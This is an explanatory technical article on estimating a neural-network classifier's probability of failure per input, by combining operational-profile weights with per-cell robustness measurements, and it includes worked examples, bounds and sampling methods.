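# Estimating a classifier's failure probability from operational profiles and robustness verification

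## What is being estimated, and why is test accuracy not enough?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a camera frame "red light" or "green light". Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. Before using a classifier in a vehicle, an aircraft or a hospital, people need to know how often it will be wrong there. Where lives depend on it, the tolerable error rate is usually very small. From 2020 onwards, a group of researchers centred on the University of Liverpool developed a method for estimating how often a classifier will fail in use. The method combines data on the inputs the classifier receives in use with measurements of how its output responds to small changes in those inputs.

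### The failure probability per input

Reliability engineers distinguish systems that run all the time, such as flight-control software, from systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. Each call is a *demand*. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, treat a classifier as an on-demand system. Each camera image is one demand, and the classifier's label for it is either right or wrong. The quantity to estimate is the classifier's *failure probability per input*, the chance that it mislabels the next input it receives in use.

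Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write this as an integral:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, and $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it does not. $Op(x)$ is the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. Where the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum. (The group's papers abbreviate $\lambda$ to *pmi*, and the older software literature has *pfd*, probability of failure on demand, for much the same thing.)

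To see the effect of the weighting, suppose a classifier receives only four possible images, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and mislabels exactly one of them. If it mislabels the image with probability 0.09, then $\lambda$ is 0.09. If it mislabels the rarest one, $\lambda$ is 0.01. The classifier is wrong on a quarter of its possible inputs either way, but its users see nine times as many mistakes in the first case.

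*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) gives the probability of processing $N$ independent inputs without a failure as $(1-\lambda)^N$. A classifier with a $\lambda$ of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of classifying 1,000 images without a mistake. The integral counts all mistakes equally. If only some are dangerous, such as reading a red light as green, an assessor can set $I(x)$ to 1 for those alone.

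A trained classifier that no longer learns will normally give the same output for the same input every time. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) accepts this and attributes the randomness of failures to the unpredictable arrival of inputs. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the sign-detecting component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight, and Pai works backwards from such an allowance to the share of individual images in which the network can be allowed to miss a sign.

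### Reliability belongs to a system in a given use

A classifier's failure probability depends on how it is used, because the integral includes $Op(x)$. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook on software reliability, similarly defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time "in a specified environment". An operational profile describes that environment by giving the probability of each kind of use. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone service, 0.18 of operations are answered voice calls, 0.17 are unanswered voice calls, 0.15 are fax calls, and other operations make up the rest. A fault in the fax code would have little effect on a customer who never sends faxes.

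A model's failure rate can depend heavily on which questions a user asks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If those scores are percentages of correct answers, a user whose questions resemble the easier set 90% of the time and the harder set 10% of the time would get about 13% wrong answers. A user with the reverse mix would get about 41%.

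### Looking for faults and estimating failures

Engineers test software for two purposes, and results from one kind of testing cannot always be used for the other. In *debug testing*, they try to provoke failures so that they can fix the cause. In *operational* or *assessment testing*, they run the software on inputs like those it would receive in use and count the failures. Zhao compares this with learning to drive, where an instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to know how the candidate drives on an ordinary road.

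The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Frankl and colleagues doubt that faults can be counted at all, because two teams debugging the same program may change different things and so list different faults. Faults are even harder to identify in a neural network, because its mistakes come from millions of learned numbers and seldom from a single line that someone could correct.

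Debug testing can still be the better way to improve a program. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with a single set of failing inputs, which ordinary use hits with probability $q$ and a debug test hits with probability $d$. If the tester runs $T$ tests and repairs the program if any of them fails, the expected failure probability is $q(1-d)^T$ after debug testing and $q(1-q)^T$ after operational testing. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000 and $d$ is 1 in 100, 300 debug tests will find the problem about 95% of the time, and 300 operational tests only about 3% of the time. But the tester does not know $d$, and so cannot use a run of debug tests without a failure to estimate $q$, which is what the user cares about.

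Testers can estimate $\lambda$ even if they select failure-prone cases more often than they would occur in use, provided they know how much more often and reweight the outcomes to match the operational profile. Without that correction, a score on deliberately hard cases is not an estimate of $\lambda$.

Both kinds of testing also need an *oracle*, which decides whether an output was correct. For a labelled test set, the oracle is the people who labelled it. Frankl and colleagues assume a perfect oracle, which detects every failure. Real reference labels contain errors, and Zhao insists on distinguishing an actual failure from the judgement that one occurred.

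### What test accuracy measures

Test accuracy is the share of a labelled test set that a classifier gets right, and one minus that share is an estimate of the failure probability $\lambda$. If the test inputs are independent draws from the operational profile and the classifier mislabels $k$ out of $n$, the probability of that outcome is proportional to $\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{n-k}$, which is largest when $\lambda = k/n$. This is the sense in which Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe ordinary accuracy testing as a maximum-likelihood estimate. The estimate can be a good one. With 200 mistakes in 10,000 images, it is 2%, and its standard error, $\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)/n}$, is 0.14 percentage points.

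The estimate is only as good as the test set's resemblance to future use. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples from each category because they want the classifier to do well on all of them. Accuracy on such a set measures performance when the categories are about equally common, which may never be the case in operation.

Even with ideal test data, rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose one classifier has a $\lambda$ of 1 in 10,000 and another has a $\lambda$ of 1 in 100,000. The first will classify 10,000 test images without a mistake about 37% of the time, and the second about 90% of the time. When either does, $k/n$ is zero, which is not a credible estimate, and the test gives little evidence about whether the classifier meets a strict requirement or misses it by a factor of ten.

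Plain testing needs large samples because failures are rare. The smaller the $\lambda$ that someone wants to claim, the more labelled inputs they need. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the need for large samples to the enormous number of images that could exist, but that number does not affect the sample size needed under random sampling, because the standard error depends only on $n$ and $\lambda$.

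### Robustness, and why it must be to the true label

Labelling a test image takes effort, and the test shows only whether the classifier is right or wrong on that image. Robustness measurements are meant to get more information from each labelled image.

Neural networks have a known weakness to *adversarial examples*. An adversarial example is an input that is very close to another one, often so close that a person sees no difference, but gets a different label from the classifier. "Close" can be made exact by defining a small region $\eta$ around an input $x$. In the Liverpool papers, $\eta$ is usually the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. The classifier is *locally robust* at $x$ if its output stays the same throughout $\eta$.

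That definition has a yes-or-no answer, and formal verification tools try to prove it one way or the other. The alternative is a probability:

$$R(\eta, y) = \int_{\eta} I_{\{\text{output is } y\}}(x)\;Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\,dx$$

$R(\eta, y)$ is the chance that an input from the region gets the label $y$, when inputs are distributed within the region as they would be in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer this version, for reasons they take from earlier work on statistical robustness. Under the yes-or-no version, a region counts as "not robust" whether one in a billion of its inputs is adversarial or half of them are, though the practical difference is vast. Real applications also tolerate some risk, so they don't need proof that the probability of an adversarial input is exactly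 zero. The yes-or-no version is more natural when an attacker can search for the one bad image. Zhao treats that case as security, separate from reliability.

Neither version of robustness measures whether the classifier's output is correct. Both papers illustrate this with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. It is perfectly robust, since no change to an image alters its output, but it is useless as a classifier. Its $\lambda$ is the share of inputs that are not dogs, which is 3% in a kennel where 97% of the pictures show dogs and close to 100% in a cattery. Robustness bears on reliability only when $y$ is the true label of the inputs in $\eta$. Zhao and colleagues call this special case *astuteness*, a term from earlier work. Astuteness is the classifier's reliability inside the region, and one minus astuteness is the failure probability there. Their method computes this failure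 probability for many small regions and weights each by how often inputs fall in it during use.

The integral for $\lambda$ already includes every input that the classifier gets wrong, adversarial or not, in proportion to how often it occurs, so adversarial examples are not an extra risk to be added to it. Zhao warns explicitly against counting this variation again where representative sampling has already captured it. Robustness can provide evidence with fewer human labels, but only if all the inputs near $x$ share its true label. One label then covers the whole region, and an assessor can run the classifier on thousands of variations of $x$ without asking anyone for another.

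The sampling version, too, only requires the assessor to run the classifier and record its outputs. The method is *model-agnostic* in the sense that the assessor needs no access to the network's internal values or architecture, and could assess a decision tree or a program behind a closed interface in the same way. However, the classifier must be fully trained and stay fixed while the assessment applies.

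### Where the method comes from

John Musa set out operational profiles for software engineers in a 1993 article, and the Liverpool papers take the idea from there. Dividing up the input space comes from *partition testing*, in which testers split a program's possible inputs into classes whose members should behave alike, then try one or a few inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that this is mostly no better than testing at random. In one simulated case, taken from an earlier study, 32 random tests were as good at exposing a failure as one test in each of 25 classes. Partitioning had a clear advantage only when testers already had a good idea where the failures were. Hamlet and Taylor judged that partition testing, as usually practised, has "little value" for gaining confidence from tests that succeed.

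Their analysis nevertheless includes the two quantities used in the later method: the probability that a random input falls in each class and the failure rate within each class. They also saw that the usual practice of letting one test represent a whole class works only if all its members succeed or all fail, which nobody can guarantee. The Liverpool method makes the weaker assumption that all inputs in a small region have the same true label. It then measures how often the classifier fails inside the region instead of relying on a single test.

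The step from there to neural networks came in the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which proposes a *safety case*: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Their illustration has inputs along a line. Around a number of points on it, a verification tool has proved that the classifier's output does not change, and these verified stretches cover all of the line except a fraction $\epsilon$ (here a share of length, no longer a pixel distance). If inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere, the next one lands outside the verified stretches with probability $\epsilon$, and so $\lambda \le \epsilon$. (The text calls this a lower bound, but the formula, rightly, makes it an upper one.)

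The inequality holds only under conditions. Zhao and colleagues name two: the tool must be free of error, and every neighbour of a verified point must share that point's true label. The classifier must also be right at the verified points themselves, or the always-"dog" program would pass with $\epsilon = 0$. Since an assessor can never be sure of such things, the paper attaches a degree of confidence $\theta$ to the bound:

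$$\Pr(\lambda \le \epsilon) = \theta$$

Robustness verification supplies a starting belief about the classifier's failure probability, which records of actual operation then strengthen or weaken. The update uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, which computes the lowest confidence in a claim that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs would give.

The 2020 paper contains no experiment on a real classifier. A year later, Zhao, Huang and colleagues turned the proposal into a working estimate of $\lambda$. They replaced the evenly spread inputs on the line with an operational profile fitted to data. Dong and colleagues extended the estimate to larger images and to robots.

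## How are usage data and robustness results combined?

Zhao (2021) set out the method's four steps in a short talk, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*. An assessor divides the input space into small regions called *cells*, estimates how often inputs fall in each cell during use, measures how often the classifier fails in each cell, and adds up the products of these two numbers across all cells.

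Dong and colleagues explain the steps with a small problem that Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and railway signals, published as a challenge. Each input is a point in the unit square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and has one of two labels, which might stand for a red and a green traffic light. The points come from a distribution unknown to the contestants, who must train a classifier and then state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point.

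### From an integral to a weighted sum

The failure probability $\lambda$ is the integral of $I(x)\,Op(x)$ over all possible inputs. Suppose that the cells $c_1, \dots, c_m$ cover the whole input space without overlapping. The integral is then the sum of the integrals over the separate cells:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

The *cell weight* $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $c_i$:

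$$Op_i = \int_{c_i} Op(x)\,dx$$

Inside the cell, $Op(x)$ equals the cell weight times the distribution of inputs within the cell, $Op(x) = Op_i \cdot Op(x \mid x \in c_i)$. The weight is the same for every $x$ in the cell, so it can move outside the integral:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \int_{c_i} I(x)\,Op(x \mid x \in c_i)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The remaining integral, $\lambda_i$, is the *cell failure probability*, the chance that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from cell $i$. If all inputs in the cell share the true label $y_i$, then $\lambda_i = 1 - R(c_i, y_i)$, where $R(c_i, y_i)$ is the cell's astuteness. Robustness results enter the calculation through $\lambda_i$, which Dong and colleagues call "unastuteness".

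The formula is exact for cells of any size and shape, and other researchers use it with much coarser divisions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, divide the use of a language model into domains such as law and coding, and coding into languages such as Python and C++. They apply weights at each level, so a Python developer and the company that sells the model can each get a figure for their own use.

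In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) divide inputs into only two groups. They study a system in which three language models read a chemical's page on a European Union website and vote on which official hazard statements apply to it. Their upper estimate of the system's failure probability is 0.0336 for substances with a single hazard statement and 0.0691 for substances with more than one. They assume that 20% of requests concern the first group and 80% the second, which gives an overall estimate of 0.2 × 0.0336 + 0.8 × 0.0691 = 0.062.

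Coarse groups like these contain questions with many different correct answers, so the assessor needs the correct answer to each test question. The Liverpool group uses small cells so that one true label can apply to every input in a cell.

The formula also separates how often users make a certain request from how they phrase or format it, a distinction Zhao draws in the 2026 paper on language models. For example, a calculator's users may type "17+25" with or without spaces. The share of users who want that sum corresponds to the cell weight, and the mix of ways they type it corresponds to the distribution inside the cell.

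### Step 1: dividing the input space

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same true label. Dong and colleagues choose the size using *r-separation*, the property that inputs with different true labels are at least $2r$ apart. Distance again means the largest difference in any one coordinate. They estimate $r$ at 0.004013 from the distances between differently labelled points in the Siemens data.

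They then choose cells with sides of 0.004, just below that estimate. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each with an area of 0.000016. (The paper calls 0.004 the cell's radius, but it is the side length. A radius of 0.004 would give only 125 × 125 cells.) Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so collected points with different labels cannot share a cell.

That guarantee covers only the points collected so far. As labelled data accumulate, the smallest observed distance between points with different labels can shrink but never grow. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the estimate of $r$ and dividing the space again if it changes significantly. The computation required grows quickly as the cells get smaller. For a second, denser set of artificial points, they estimated $r$ at 0.002001 and chose sides of 0.002, which produced 250,000 cells.

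### Step 2: estimating the cell weights

Estimating a cell's weight as the share of collected inputs that fall in it works for a few large groups but not for 62,500 small cells. Even 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 cells empty. Each empty cell would get a weight of zero, so the sum would leave out any failures in it.

Dong and colleagues use *kernel density estimation* instead, which lets each data point count towards the area around it as well. A *density* is a probability per unit of length, area or volume. In Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, the method amounts to replacing each data point with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Where many data points lie close together, their bumps overlap and the estimated density is high. For $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with $d$ coordinates each, the estimate at a place $x$ is

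$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{nh^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

The *kernel* $K$ is the shape of each bump, often the bell curve of the normal distribution, and the *bandwidth* $h$ sets the bump's width. The factor $1/(nh^d)$ scales the bumps so that each contributes a probability of $1/n$, for a total of 1.

For example, a bell-curve kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 can estimate the density of three data points on a line, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.25, halfway between the first two points, the estimated density is 2.35 because both of their bumps are high there. At 0.7, under the single point, it is 1.33. At 0.5, where there are no data nearby, it is still 0.37. A cell of length 0.01 centred on 0.25 would therefore get a weight of about 2.35 × 0.01 = 0.0235.

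Dong and colleagues print the formula with $1/(nh)$, which is correct only for data with one coordinate. The Siemens points have two coordinates, so the factor should be $1/(nh^2)$. With the group's bandwidth of 0.2, the printed formula would give a total probability of 0.2 instead of 1.

#### Choosing the bandwidth

According to Chen, the choice of kernel makes little difference, but the bandwidth $h$ matters a great deal. The estimate follows random variation in the sample if $h$ is too small and loses real features of the distribution if $h$ is too large. The error from smoothing is proportional to $h^2$, while the variance from a limited sample is proportional to $1/(nh^d)$.

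For the Siemens data, the group chose $h = 0.2$ by *cross-validation*, which fits the estimate to part of the data with various bandwidths and keeps the bandwidth that best predicts the rest. This bandwidth is 50 times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells get almost the same weight. The estimated profile can therefore show that the middle of the square is busier than the corners, but not that one cell is much busier than the next.

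A wide bandwidth also causes errors at the edges of the square. A data point on an edge has half of its bump outside, where no input can occur. Chen notes that the smoothing error near a sudden drop in density like this one is proportional to $h$, which is worse than the usual $h^2$. For points spread evenly over the square, a bell-curve kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 would put about 29% of the total probability outside it (own calculation). The cell weights would then add up to about 0.71, and the estimate of $\lambda$ would be too low by a similar proportion. The Siemens points are denser near the middle, so the loss there should be smaller. An assessor can check by adding up the weights, and can divide each by the total if they add up to less than 1. Kernels designed for boundaries can also reduce the error.

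#### From density to weight

A cell's exact weight is the integral of the density over the cell. Dong and colleagues take a shortcut and multiply the density at the cell's centre, $x_{c_i}$, by the cell's volume $v_c$:

$$\widehat{Op}_i = \widehat{Op}(x_{c_i})\,v_c$$

In two dimensions, the "volume" is the cell's area, here 0.000016. If the density were 1 everywhere, each cell would get a weight of 0.000016, or 1/62,500. A cell with a density of 3 at its centre would get 0.000048. In this example, the shortcut causes an error below 0.1% of the weight, because the bell-curve kernel is 50 times as wide as a cell and the density is nearly flat across each cell (own calculation).

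#### How uncertain are the weights?

A different sample of inputs would have given different weights. To estimate how different, the group uses the *bootstrap*, a way of imitating repeated data collection with only one dataset. The assessor draws $n$ points at random from the $n$ collected points, putting each back after drawing it, so that some points appear several times and others not at all. The assessor then fits a new density to this sample and repeats the procedure $B$ times. The variance of the $B$ densities at a given place is the estimated variance there:

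$$\hat\sigma_B^2(x) = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\widehat{Op}^{\,b}(x) - \hat\mu_B(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\widehat{Op}^{\,b}$ is the density from the $b$-th sample and $\hat\mu_B$ is the average of all $B$ densities. The weight is the density times $v_c$, so its variance is $v_c^2\,\hat\sigma_B^2(x_{c_i})$.

The bootstrap measures only the scatter that comes from having a limited sample. If the bandwidth is too wide, all $B$ densities will be too smooth in the same way, and their agreement will make the estimate seem more accurate than it is. Chen warns that intervals that ignore this error may contain the true density much less often than their stated 95%. The bootstrap also cannot detect whether the whole dataset came from the wrong place.

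Where a few large groups are enough, counting the requests in each group avoids the smoothing problem. Tunctürk and colleagues propose taking the counts from a request log and giving each weight as an interval. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged requests belong to group $k$, the interval runs from $m_k/(s+M)$ to $(m_k+s)/(s+M)$. Here $s$ is the strength of the assessor's starting belief, expressed as a number of extra requests that could all fall inside the group or all outside it. With $s = 2$ and 5 requests out of 100, the weight lies between 0.049 and 0.069. With 500 out of 10,000, it lies between 0.0500 and 0.0502. The interval reflects only the choice of starting belief. Chance variation adds further uncertainty, which is larger in the log of 100 requests, with a standard error of about 0.02. In their example, the researchers had no usage log and set the weights themselves.

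### Step 3: estimating the cell failure probabilities

For each cell, the assessor needs a true label and a failure rate $\lambda_i$. If the labelled data points in a cell all have the same label, the whole cell takes that label. If they have different labels, Dong and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to 1. If a cell has no data, they use the classifier's majority output as the label.

In the Siemens example, the group then runs the classifier on random points in the cell and uses the share it mislabels as the estimate of $\lambda_i$. With $n_i$ points, the variance of this estimate is $\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)/(n_i-1)$. Other ways of measuring $\lambda_i$, including formal proof, can replace this one without changing the rest of the calculation. The whole procedure took about 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for all 62,500 cells.

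### Step 4: adding up the products

The table shows the last step for an imaginary classifier with only four cells (own calculation).

| Cell | Weight | Failure probability | Product | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 4% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | 7% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 15% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 74% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0136 | 100% |

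The classifier will mislabel about 136 of every 10,000 inputs. Cell D is the rarest cell but accounts for about 100 of those mistakes. It occurs 12 times less often than cell A, but the classifier's failure rate there is 200 times as high. Eliminating every failure in cell D would reduce $\lambda$ to 0.0036, while eliminating every failure in cell A would reduce it only to 0.0130.

The estimate is also sensitive to errors in cell D's weight. If 10% of inputs fell in cell D and 55% in cell A, $\lambda$ would be 0.0236, about 70% higher.

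#### The unweighted cell average

A simpler summary is the *unweighted cell average*, which counts every cell equally:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i$$

Dong and colleagues call the unweighted average across cells ACU, for "average cell unastuteness", and report it alongside $\lambda$ for comparison. In the four-cell example, ACU is (0.001 + 0.004 + 0.02 + 0.2)/4 = 0.056, about four times the correct figure, because it weights the rare cell D as heavily as the common cell A.

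The unweighted average equals $\lambda$ when all cells are equally likely. It is too high when the failure-prone cells are rarer than average, as here, and too low when they are more common. If the four weights were reversed, with 0.05 for cell A and 0.60 for cell D, $\lambda$ would be 0.125 and the unweighted average would still be 0.056. The unweighted average is therefore not a cautious substitute for missing usage data. In the Siemens example, the border between the two labels, where mistakes are most likely, runs through the heavily used middle of the square, so the weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted one.

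The unweighted average also depends on how the assessor draws the cells. Splitting cell D into two halves with the same failure probability would raise the average to 0.085 but leave $\lambda$ at 0.0136.

Dong and colleagues summarise their approach as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL stands for deep learning. An assessor cannot calculate reliability from this equation. The actual formula multiplies weights by failure probabilities cell by cell and has no single number for generalisability.

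### The variance and the upper bound

In practice, the assessor has only estimates of the weights and failure probabilities. Dong and colleagues assume that all these unknown quantities are independent of each other. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the estimate of $\lambda$ is

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i]$$

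Independence also gives a formula for the variance of each product, and lets the assessor add the variances up:

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i] \Big)$$

Each cell contributes three terms. The first comes from uncertainty about the cell's weight and matters most where the classifier often fails. The second comes from uncertainty about the cell's failure probability and matters most where inputs are common. The third, usually tiny, comes from both uncertainties together.

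The sum has many terms, so the group treats the uncertainty about $\lambda$ as approximately normal. The upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ is then

$$Ub_{1-\alpha} = E[\lambda] + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$$

The multiplier $z_{1-\alpha}$ comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 1.96 for 97.5%. It multiplies the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For small probabilities, the standard deviation is much larger than the variance. For example, a variance of 0.000004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002.

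If each weight in the four-cell example has a standard error of 10% of its value, and the assessor measured each failure probability with 1,000 random inputs, the variance of $\lambda$ is about 0.0000023 and its standard deviation is about 0.0015. The 97.5% upper bound is then 0.0136 + 1.96 × 0.0015, or about 0.0166 (own calculation).

Cell D accounts for 62% of that variance, mostly because its weight is uncertain. Running the classifier on a million more inputs from cell D would take little effort but would remove less than a fifth of the total variance. To narrow the bound much further, the assessor would need better data on how often such inputs occur. The calculation relies on the independence assumption, which cannot hold exactly because the weights must add up to 1.

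### When there are too many cells

Testing every cell is possible only when inputs have very few coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so dividing the range of each number into just two parts would give more than $10^{924}$ cells.

Dong and colleagues therefore make two changes for images. They estimate the density in a compressed space, using a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to represent each image by a few numbers and approximately reconstruct it from them. In their experiments on two standard image collections, they used 8 and 16 numbers. They also test only $k$ randomly selected regions, each surrounding the autoencoder's reconstruction of a collected image.

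Kernel density estimation needs a lot of data even in the compressed spaces. Chen's formulas for the error and the best bandwidth imply that the average squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Halving it takes about 3 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 8 times in 8 dimensions and 32 times in 16.

With $w_i$ for the estimated weight of region $i$, the formulas for the $k$ selected regions are

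$$E[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,E[\lambda_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad V[\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,E[\lambda_i]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} - E[\lambda]^2\right)$$

The variance now depends on how much the failure probability differs between the selected regions, and no longer includes the uncertainty about each region's weight and failure probability.

The first formula gives too much weight to common kinds of image. Its $k$ regions surround collected images, and the method assumes that these images already occur in the dataset about as often as in use. Common kinds of image are therefore more likely to be selected, and the formula then gives them extra weight for being common. The weights would be right if the regions were chosen uniformly at random from all cells.

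The effect can be large. Suppose the four cells in the earlier example have equal volumes and an assessor selects regions by picking data points at random. With a large sample, the formula would give a $\lambda$ of about 0.0030 instead of 0.0136 (own calculation). A plain average over the selected regions would give the right answer, because the selection already reflects how often each cell occurs. Dong and colleagues also report this plain average for their image experiments, but call it the unweighted cell average.

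### The seven assumptions

The weighted sum is exact, so the method's assumptions all concern the estimates that go into it. Dong and colleagues state seven, and doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker ones. The 2021 workshop paper by Zhao and colleagues has only six and numbers them differently, starting with independence. In the journal version's order, the assumptions are:

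1. Inputs with different true labels lie at least some distance $2r$ apart, and the existing data are sufficient to estimate $r$.
2. The collected dataset is a sample from the operational profile and so represents future use.
3. All inputs in a cell smaller than $r$ have the same true label.
4. In every cell, the classifier is more accurate than random guessing.
5. Inputs within a cell follow a uniform distribution, so that every point in the cell is equally likely.
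6. The cell weights and cell failure probabilities are all independent of each other as unknown quantities.
7. When the assessor tests only $k$ regions, the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty, and errors in the individual weights and failure probabilities are negligible.

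## How is the failure probability inside one small region measured?

Once a cell has a true label $y_i$, the assessor can measure its failure probability $\lambda_i$. (If the cell contains no labelled data, its label is uncertain, which is a separate problem.) The main methods differ in the inputs they require and the results they produce.

| Method | What the assessor supplies | What comes back |
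|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | A classifier to run, and a distribution of inputs within the cell | An estimate of $\lambda_i$ and its standard error |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | The same, plus the classifier's score for every label | An estimate of $\lambda_i$, even if it is very small |
| Formal verification | The network's structure and learned numbers, but no distribution | A proof that every input in a region gets the right label, an input that does not, or no answer in the time allowed |

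### Simple random sampling

Statisticians call the method of the Siemens example *simple Monte Carlo*: the estimate of $\lambda_i$ is the share of $n$ random inputs that the classifier mislabels. As a share of $\lambda_i$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda_i}{n\,\lambda_i}}$$

When the failure probability $\lambda_i$ is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of mistakes. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 mistakes, which takes about 100 million samples if $\lambda_i$ is one in a million (own calculation).

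Small networks can process that many samples easily. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran 10 billion samples through a network with six inputs in about three minutes. But they needed about an hour to run 5 million samples through an image classifier with about 2 million parameters (learned numbers). At that speed, 100 million samples would take about 20 hours for a single region.

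#### When no sample fails

If the classifier labels every sample in the cell correctly, the estimate of $\lambda_i$ is zero, and so is the estimated variance, which is proportional to $\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)$. The cell then adds nothing to the estimate of $\lambda$ or to its upper bound, as if someone had proved that the classifier makes no errors there.

A thousand correct answers are much weaker evidence than that. If the failure probability in a cell is $p$, the classifier gets 1,000 inputs in a row right with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound for the cell is about 0.003, not zero (own calculation). In the four-cell example above, cell A receives 60% of inputs and has a failure probability of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 inputs from cell A would contain no mistakes about 37% of the time, and the formula would then omit the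 cell's entire contribution of 0.0006.

One possible fix is to assume at first that all values of $\lambda_i$ are equally likely. After 1,000 correct answers, the expected value of $\lambda_i$ is then about 0.001, and so is its standard deviation. This is reasonable for a single cell but not for the 62,500 cells of the Siemens example. The estimate of $\lambda$ would be about 0.001 even if the classifier had made no mistakes in 62.5 million samples, because the initial assumption would add a little failure probability to every cell.

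Bounding all the cells together is better. If the assessor takes 1,000 samples from every cell and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is about 0.003 times the largest cell weight (own calculation, treating the weights as known). That is 0.0018 for the four-cell example and far less for thousands of small cells. But the bound requires samples from every cell, which is impossible for images.

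### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Simple sampling records only whether each answer was right or wrong. Splitting also uses how close the classifier came to a mistake. If $z_j(x)$ is the classifier's score for label $j$, the closeness to a mistake is

$$g(x) = \max_{j \neq y_i} z_j(x) - z_{y_i}(x)$$

A value of −3 means that the correct label scores 3 points above the next-highest label, and a value of 0 or more counts as a mistake. Webb and colleagues compare the scores with the label the classifier gives the original image, but to estimate $\lambda_i$, the assessor must use the cell's true label. The method doesn't work with an interface that returns only the top label.

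Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Between the lowest possible value of $g$ and zero, the procedure sets levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. An input can only reach a level if it also reaches all the lower ones, so, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\lambda_i = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(g(x) \ge L_k \,\big|\, g(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

Webb and colleagues estimate the factors one after another:

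1. Draw $N$ inputs from the cell and compute $g$ for each.
2. Set the first level so that 10% of the inputs reach it. The first factor is then 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move each copy by $M$ small random steps, cancelling any step that would leave the cell or take $g$ below the level. The copies spread out over the part of the cell that lies above the level. (The cancelling rule is a case of the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm.)
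5. Set the next level in the same way from the new inputs, and continue until at least 10% of the inputs are mistakes. The share of mistakes is the last factor.

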